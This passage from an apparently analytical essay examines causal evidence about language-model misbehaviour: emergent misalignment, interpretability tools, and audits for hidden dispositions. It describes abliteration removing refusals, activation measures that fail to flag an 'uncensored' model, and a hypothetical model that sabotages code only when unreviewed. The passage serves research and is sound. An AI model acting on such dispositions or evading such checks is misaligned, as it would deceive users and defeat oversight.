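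Models with the same rate can also behave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Both models in such a pair would have the same value of Y in a comparison across models, so a researcher might look for one mechanism behind two different problems.

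Evidence about the mechanism is less widespread than evidence about the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies OpenAI's method in several training domains and improves it by cancelling out changes that come only from fine-tuning on a subject. But the researchers then chose features by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, toxic content or a mocking tone. This could easily exclude features that mattered but were described differently, so the personas that remain are weak evidence that personas are the mechanism.

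### Fine-tuned models may be too easy to read

Almost all of this evidence comes from models fine-tuned briefly on one kind of text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves traces that ordinary training may not. The researchers examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned, built on seven base and chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

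Researchers fed 10,000 samples of ordinary text to each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, a tool that translates activations into words turned the difference into "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer was about tripling your risk to earn big returns.

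They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The traces seem to come from what all the training examples have in common. If every example is about risky investments, the network can lower its training error by favouring that subject whatever the prompt. When the researchers removed this bias, performance got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared, although in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well.

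A change this prominent is easy to find among 2.1 million features. Normal post-training covers thousands of subjects at once, and whatever makes a model sycophantic may be a small change among many others. Wang and colleagues similarly say they expected the relevant feature to be among the most visible changes, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. The toxic persona feature still stood out in their mixtures with 5% bad data, which is somewhat reassuring, but the other 95% was good advice or code of the same kind, rather than the varied text of normal training.

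### Reading activations and predicting behaviour

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had trained in on purpose. An automated system named CHIVE collected 30 answers to each of many prompts and picked out odd behaviour, such as a particular coding mistake. For each oddity, an AI investigator made 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a Gemma model made an error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names, so the obvious edit was to rename them.

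The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, the odd behaviour and one proposed edit, asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, and checked its answers against the measured results. Some copies could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and after several attempts to make better use of the tools.

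The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma example, one tool's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases the output missed the relevant fact or misled the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The predictor had to guess the causal relation from what appeared together, much as a researcher does with a table of models.

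The researchers picked the three tools because each had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. We would expect that earlier success if narrow fine-tuning makes models unusually easy to interpret, although the earlier tests also involved different tasks. The predictors could only read activations, so the study isn't evidence against steering or replacing components. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools might do better on behaviours such as deliberate concealment, which could have a clearer internal representation. Anthropic uses such tools in its published safety assessments of new models, where there is often no known correct answer to check the results against. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are valuable there, but conclude that causal claims based on their output are only suggestive.

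### An internal measure compared across 14 models

We could also add an internal measurement to a comparison of many models, as another column in the spreadsheet. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, did this for harmful requests. He took 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home, and found the direction in the activations that runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, and σ is the typical spread within each group, then

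separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ.

A model with high separation processes the two kinds of request very differently. Messenger compared separation with how often each of 14 models complied with 20 harmful requests. Models with more separation tended to comply less (Pearson correlation −0.546, p = 0.043), but the rank correlation was not significant (−0.423, p = 0.13).

The result is significant only if Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is included. This model has the highest separation, 8.37, which is above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95 because the method picks the direction that best separates the prompts in the sample and so tends to overestimate separation. Without this model, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.47 (p ≈ 0.10). Nine of the 14 models also derive from Llama, so they aren't independent.

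A larger sample could settle whether the correlation is real, but it would still not show that separation makes models refuse. Some of the models are modified copies of others in the sample, and these are more informative than the correlation:

| Model | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
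| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 57% |
| DarkIdol, an "uncensored" version of it | 5.45 | 97% |

Abliteration removes refusals by finding the direction associated with refusing and editing the network to suppress it. In Gemma, this completely changed the behaviour but barely affected the separation. The edited model apparently still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but no longer uses the difference to decide whether to refuse. Separation is therefore not enough to produce refusal. It might still be necessary, since the five models with separation below 2 all complied with at least 75% of the requests. But those models also had little or no effective safety training, and that lack could lower separation and refusal by different routes. Safety training would then be a common cause of both, and separation would correlate with refusal without affecting it.

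Messenger found that a second measure, the angle between the original direction and the direction in the modified copy, reveals the change in Gemma. Neither measure detects anything wrong with DarkIdol. Whatever makes it comply may lie in later layers or in another part of the computation that these measures don't cover.

### What a general claim about a mechanism requires

In a position paper, Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's levels to refusal. They ask researchers to settle four things before claiming that a finding about a model's internals will generalise. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature is a good example to apply them to.

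The researchers first need an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. "Does the toxic persona cause misalignment?" is too vague, but they could ask how much the rate of misaligned answers to the 44 prompts changes when they add a specified multiple of the feature's direction at GPT-4o's middle layer.

They also need to specify the class of interventions. Adding a direction at every token and restoring the feature to its original strength are different interventions, and they can produce very different results, as in the invented example with 18 and 5 points. A claim based on one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

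Researchers then have to say which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues call this set of explanations an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Using a sparse autoencoder alone leaves many explanations in this class, because it finds one economical way to describe the activations and there may be others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists known problems with the method, including features that split, duplicate or change with the random seed.

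Steering experiments rule out some explanations of emergent misalignment, but at least three remain. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character learned in pretraining. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning breaks the restraints developers added, and the model falls back on its default behaviour. Costa and Vicente propose that the model becomes worse at representing characters and keeping them distinct, in addition to any shift towards a malicious character.

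Some evidence counts against lost restraint as the full explanation. Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and before fine-tuning it gave misaligned answers to only 7% of the test prompts, all in a few narrow areas. The model fine-tuned on insecure code also kept refusing most harmful requests. To study the loss of distinct characters, Costa and Vicente had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In Qwen3, the activations for different roles also varied along fewer dimensions after training on insecure code. But the researchers measured this loss of variety without reversing it, so it could be a side effect that doesn't contribute to the misaligned answers.

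The remaining requirement concerns transport, or when a result carries over to other prompts, models or training. The feature exists only in one autoencoder for GPT-4o. To test the claim in Llama, researchers would have to train another autoencoder, find a matching feature by a rule fixed in advance, and steer that feature on new prompts. The claim would be much stronger if the matching feature worked both in narrow fine-tunes and in models trained on varied data.

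Better training data could also narrow the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a method that finds concepts by observing how texts vary, which can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. The same may be true of tone and intent, since characters in fiction who mean harm often sound like villains. Researchers could fine-tune one model on courteous answers that contain harmful advice and another on abusive answers that contain sound advice. If the "toxic persona" feature rose only in the abusive model, its name would describe a way of speaking, and the harmful advice would need another cause.

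## Is a mechanism needed to explain, predict or decide?

Wang and colleagues had to do a lot of work to find part of one mechanism in one model. A developer that already knows that a change in training makes its models safer might doubt that such work is worthwhile. Whether it is depends on what the developer wants to do with knowledge of the mechanism. It also depends on what it takes to explain something, which people disputed long before language models existed.

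### What counts as an explanation

The social theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1983 that "to explain is to provide a mechanism, to open up the black box". Olsson-Yaouzis (2013), in *The Scylla and Charybdis of Analytical Sociology*, quotes this as an early statement of the mechanist position. A black box is a link between a cause and an outcome whose workings are unknown. The sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg likewise ask for a plausible account of what links an input to an output.

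In *Explanations by mechanisms in the social sciences*, Opp (2005) gives the example that children of divorced parents are more likely to divorce. For a mechanist, an explanation must show how the parents' divorce has this effect, as well as naming it as the cause. One possible mechanism is that these children come to see divorce more favourably, and so put less effort into saving a troubled marriage.

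In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a relation between X and Y can be explanatory even if we don't know the mechanism connecting them. On his interventionist account, the relation is explanatory if it describes how Y would change if someone intervened on X, and if it holds over at least some range of such interventions.

Both accounts can exclude empty explanations. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain why. A mechanist would say that no process connects the pills with the outcome. Woodward can reach the same verdict without any biology, because the man would not have become pregnant without the pills either.

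The accounts disagree about a case described by Broadbent (2011) in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*. Turks have known for centuries that raki, a clear spirit, goes cloudy when they add water. For Woodward, adding the water explains the cloudiness, but for Elster, nobody had explained it until someone found out that raki contains aniseed oil, which dissolves in strong alcohol but separates into tiny droplets when water dilutes it. Knowing this mechanism is useful because it implies that other aniseed spirits will also go cloudy and that adding strong alcohol will clear the glass again. Woodward can accept that the mechanism gives a deeper explanation, since these implications are also about what would happen if someone changed something. The two sides then disagree only about whether the shallower account counts as an explanation.

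That name seems to matter little to AI developers. In the halved-harm example, we can use the total effect to work out what the test score would have been without the safety training, but not to predict what will happen with differently worded requests. A developer needs to know which of these questions it is asking.

### Where the search can stop

Opp objects that a strict demand for mechanisms can never be satisfied. He considers the claim that liberalisation in Eastern Europe caused the 1989 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig. We can explain this link by adding that liberalisation made East Germans more discontented and more confident that protest could work, and that they then encouraged one another to take part. But this doesn't explain why discontent led to encouragement. Perhaps discontent activated a norm that people ought to be politically active. That answer replaces one unexplained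 link with two, from discontent to the norm and from the norm to encouragement. A chain with n intermediate steps has n + 1 links, so each step added to improve an explanation also adds an unexplained link, which makes the explanation worse by the strict standard.

Broadbent uses the regress to argue that if we had to identify a mechanism before inferring a cause, we would have no causal knowledge at all. A mechanism consists of further causes, which would need mechanisms of their own. If we eventually reached a causal link with no discoverable mechanism, we could not establish that link or any causal claim that rests on it, and if we never reached one, we would never finish identifying mechanisms.

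The regress is also a problem for a stronger form of the mechanist view. *Social explanation and causal mechanisms* defines "A caused B" to mean that a sequence of causal mechanisms leads from A to B. This definition still needs an account of what makes each step causal.

The usual reply is that inquiry may stop at the level the question requires. Olsson-Yaouzis discusses an argument against always explaining actions at the level of physics. A taxi driver who decides not to stop for someone may keep a foot steady on the pedal or press harder, and hold the wheel with one hand or two. A physical description would have to list every such variation, whereas a description of the driver's beliefs and desires covers them all. Olsson-Yaouzis adds that the same argument can justify stopping at social structures, so it does not support Hedström's preference for explaining at the level of individuals.

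How much detail someone needs about a neural network also depends on what they are deciding. Two networks with no parameter values in common may both have stored the correct facts and still imitate careless writers. A developer deciding whether to filter the web pages used for training or change the post-training needs to know whether the network has stored the facts. Someone who wants to edit the network also needs to know where they are stored, but neither person needs to know how electrons behave in the chips.

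This reply answers the regress, but it gives little practical guidance because we may not know in advance which details matter. A team that stopped after finding that its model refuses more often would not have learned that the refusals depend on certain wording. Opp himself takes a more modest position. He regards discovering a mechanism as progress, but he doesn't fault a finding because its mechanism is still unknown.

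### When extra detail misleads

In 2021 the philosopher Marina DiMarco argued that adding intermediate causes to an explanation can mislead us about the stability of a cause, meaning how widely its effect holds as circumstances change. She called this problem wishful intelligibility.

Suppose that training on user ratings makes models sycophantic in almost every model family, but through different internal mechanisms. Researchers study one model closely and trace the effect to a feature for flattery. A developer might then suppress that feature in another model and assume that training on ratings is now safe. That assumption could be wrong, because the effect is more consistent across families than the mechanism is. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an effect is general because it has been explained in detail in one model, when nobody has looked for it elsewhere.

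Knowing a correct mechanism once led many medical experts to doubt a cause that was more useful to treat. As Broadbent recounts, researchers had thoroughly documented how stomach acid causes ulcers. In many patients, however, a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes the excess acid. Many experts were sceptical of this at first because they thought bacteria could not survive in such an acidic place.

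### Is a mechanism needed to establish a cause?

So far we have assumed that X does affect Y. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that mechanisms matter at this earlier stage too. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restates what people now call the Russo-Williamson thesis. To establish a causal claim in medicine, we normally need to establish two things:

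- The cause and the effect are correlated even after we allow for potential confounders.
- Some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation.

Williamson's reason is that a correlation can be genuine without being causal. Coeliac disease and HIV, for instance, became more common over the same period for independent reasons. Evidence about mechanisms helps to rule out such coincidences, and he gives two examples of it affecting the conclusions of the International Agency for Research on Cancer. Two large studies linked the heaviest use of mobile phones to certain cancers, but the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the more likely explanation and did not treat the link as established. In 2002, human studies provided only limited evidence that aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs, causes cancer. That evidence had barely improved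 some years later, but the agency accepted that the acid causes cancer because there was by then strong evidence of how it does so.

Broadbent objects that doctors have made this demand before, and that patients died as a result. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis argued that medical students' dirty hands caused childbed fever in a Vienna hospital, and that disinfecting them would save lives. Many doctors rejected this because he had no plausible mechanism, and germ theory, which supplied one, came decades later. Broadbent argues that if a mechanism were necessary, then without germ theory we would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis today, however many hospitals had found that disinfection worked.

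Williamson's version of the thesis avoids much of this criticism because it requires evidence that a mechanism *exists*, without requiring us to know its details. Good trials alone can provide that evidence. If enough independent, well-conducted studies consistently find a large effect, and nothing else could explain it, some mechanism must be responsible. Williamson thinks these conditions are very rarely met. Broadbent interprets a causal claim as a claim that some mechanism exists. Both accept that we can establish a cause without knowing how it works, and they disagree mainly about whether evidence of a mechanism is a separate requirement.

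Williamson's case is strongest where a mechanism seems impossible. In a tongue-in-cheek trial published in 2001, Leonard Leibovici arranged a prayer in 2000 for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. The records showed that this group had had shorter stays and fevers. Hardly anyone would conclude that the prayer had worked, because nothing we know of could carry its effect back in time.

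This kind of check is much less useful for language models. All training changes a network's parameters, and the parameters produce its answers, so almost any training feature could affect almost any behaviour. It was easy to think of three ways web text could affect truthfulness, but that did little to show that the effect is real. Broadbent distinguishes showing how A could cause B from showing how it actually does. Evidence about a mechanism can help establish an effect of training only if it shows the mechanism at work in the models concerned.

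### The precedent of smoking and lung cancer

Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer before they knew the details of the mechanism. *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, said that proof of an association would have to be statistical rather than clinical. It introduced a study by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer. Researchers later worked out how chemicals in smoke damage the DNA of lung cells.

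Larger studies followed. *The case against the cigarette* describes one in which the American Cancer Society tracked 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. The death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 man-years among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had, almost ten times as high. The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Burney (1959), then US Surgeon General, gave annual death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. People who quit had a lower risk than those who continued, especially if they had stopped at least ten years earlier.

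None of this came from an experiment, and critics repeatedly raised the possibility of a hidden common cause. In letters published as *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), the statistician R. A. Fisher complained that campaigners were blaming a real rise in lung cancer on a possibly imaginary cause. He suggested that people might inherit tendencies both to smoke and to develop the disease.

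Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), replied that the excess risk was too large for such an explanation. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will have

(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1))

times the risk of non-smokers. This ratio can't exceed p₁/p₀, however dangerous the trait is, and it can't exceed k either. These are limits, and a realistic trait would have to be more unevenly distributed still. If it multiplied the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers had it, about 87% of smokers would need to have it to produce a ninefold difference. According to Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers. If even 2% of non-smokers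 had the trait, it would have to be present in 120% of heavy smokers, which is impossible.

Cornfield and colleagues also used the order of events to test a rival explanation. Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies had begun with unusually healthy non-smokers. If so, the difference in death rates should have shrunk as the years passed, but it grew. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, researchers rejected Fisher's idea in the 1950s because of trends over time. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, after smoking spread, and a population's genes do not change that fast. In 1996, long after the debate was over, a study of identical twins who differed in whether they smoked also found more lung cancer in the smokers.

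Cornfield and colleagues used some biological evidence. They reviewed experiments on laboratory animals, although critics called the results inconsistent, and Zwahlen notes that Cornfield's group couldn't truly refute every objection. A defender of the Russo-Williamson thesis can therefore say that they had some evidence that a mechanism existed. But the case supports Broadbent's view that we can be justified in acting against a cause before anyone can explain how it works.

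Comparisons across AI models lack most of what made the case against smoking strong. One difference is that the effects are much smaller. Among the ten prominent models in the MASK study, the least honest lied about 2.4 times as often as the most honest. Even if models with and without some training feature differed by that much, a hidden factor 2.4 times as common among models with the feature could explain the gap. Hormone replacement therapy shows how weak associations can mislead. Several observational studies found that it protected women from heart disease, but later randomised trials found that it increased the risk. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* reports that a hidden confounder with an odds ratio of only 1.13 with the therapy would have been enough to explain the apparent benefit.

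The arguments from time don't carry over either. Genes change slowly, which counted against Fisher, but AI developers' habits and abilities change as quickly as their training methods. Researchers could test Berkson's objection by following people for longer, whereas a released model with fixed parameters will behave the same way next year. Models also have no close equivalent of the people who gave up smoking, unless a developer retrains one without the feature. The smoking studies followed many thousands of people and measured their smoking in a common unit, cigarettes, while a comparison of models may include a few dozen related ones whose developers use the same label for different data.

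AI researchers can test a suspected cause directly by training a model with and without a certain kind of data. Cornfield could not run the equivalent experiment, which would have meant making a random half of a group of teenagers smoke for 40 years. Where a laboratory can afford such an experiment, researchers don't have to rely on arguments about how strong a hidden cause would need to be to explain a correlation.

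### Choosing between two recipes

Suppose a developer wants to use whichever of two post-training recipes leads to fewer harmful answers, in the same base model and with the same kinds of users. The developer needs a good estimate of the difference in total effect, but doesn't need to know the mechanism. Even if the better recipe works only because of odd wording in users' requests, it will keep working as long as the requests stay the same.

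The estimate should come from several training runs of each recipe, tested on a random sample of real requests. If the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points across runs of the same recipe, then with n runs of each recipe the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2/n). With five runs of each, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so a difference of 2 points would be convincing but half a point would not.

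The developer also has to measure everything it cares about. Broadbent describes how beta blockers given after surgery appeared to prevent deaths from heart attacks, but later studies found that they increased deaths overall, partly through strokes. Similarly, a training recipe that nearly eliminates harmful answers may be useless if the resulting model also refuses to do arithmetic, as one of Xue and colleagues' models did.

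A developer may even have good reason to act before it has established an effect. Williamson separates establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can make sense when action is cheap or inaction could be costly. Suppose a data filter would bring a benefit B with probability p, do harm H with probability q, and cost C in any case. It is worth adopting if

pB − qH > C.

If B and H are both 20 and C is 1, the filter's chance of helping only has to exceed its chance of harming by more than 5 percentage points. A comparison across models might be enough evidence for that. But the hormone therapy example shows why q belongs in the formula, since doctors who thought they were being cautious may have been increasing the risk.

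### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Evidence from a test may not apply when the users, the language or the model changes. Medical researchers distinguish "efficacy", a causal relationship in a particular study population, from "effectiveness", a causal relationship in the population that will receive the drug (*The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*).

If we know how the effect varies with some condition w, such as the type of request, we can calculate the effect in a new setting:

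effect in the new setting = Σ_w (effect for w) × (share of w in the new setting).

We don't need a mechanism for this calculation. But w has to include everything that both changes the effect and differs between the settings, and we must have measured the effect for every value of w that will occur. A mechanism is valuable because we can use it to work out what to include in w.

Sailors knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. In the nineteenth century, the British navy replaced lemons with limes, which seemed equivalent because they were also acidic, but contained much less of the vitamin. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* uses this example to argue that a causal effect without an explanation often isn't trustworthy enough to last in medical practice.

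A mechanism found in one model helps us predict another model's behaviour only if the same mechanism operates there, and checking this may be harder than testing the behaviour directly. A direct test is usually better when one is possible, so mechanisms matter most when it isn't, for instance because the condition lies in the future or would be dangerous to create. The best evidence would be a mechanism that researchers had found in several model families and used to make correct predictions about untested conditions, written down in advance. Information about a model's internals does not guarantee good predictions. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, three tools for reading activations did not improve predictions.

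### Certifying that a dangerous disposition is absent

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A model could be disposed to sabotage its users' code whenever it finds that nobody will review the work, without ever doing so in a test.

If a model behaves well in all of n randomly sampled situations, we can put a limit on how often it misbehaves in situations of that kind. With a true failure rate of p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 in a million conversations. If the misbehaviour requires a condition that occurs in one conversation out of 10 million, the chance of encountering it in 10,000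 tests is only about 0.1%. The condition's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection if someone can create it on purpose.

Comparing more models does not solve this problem. If we found that a type of training usually prevents sabotage, we might worry less about a new model trained that way, but we still wouldn't know whether that model is an exception.

Evidence from inside the network could help more, because it might reveal a disposition that no test has triggered. But it is much better at showing that a disposition is present than that it is absent, because one working route to sabotage is enough to prove the disposition, while ruling it out would require ruling out every route. Messenger's measures, for example, detected nothing wrong with DarkIdol, which complied with almost all harmful requests. This use therefore requires a much more detailed account of the network than the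 other two. The account would have to be complete enough to show that nothing relevant is missing, and nobody has one for a large language model.

Developers can still make a weaker claim with a number attached. They can plant dangerous dispositions in some models, ask auditors who don't know which models these are to find them, and record the detection rate. Suppose we initially give a model a 5% chance of having such a disposition, and the auditors find 80% of the planted ones without raising false alarms. If they find nothing in our model, the probability falls to

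(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%.

The result depends on how closely planted dispositions resemble ones that arise in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning seems to leave unusually clear traces, so auditors may find planted dispositions more easily than naturally occurring ones. If they would detect 30% of the naturally occurring ones, the same clean audit would reduce the probability from 5% to only about 3.6%.
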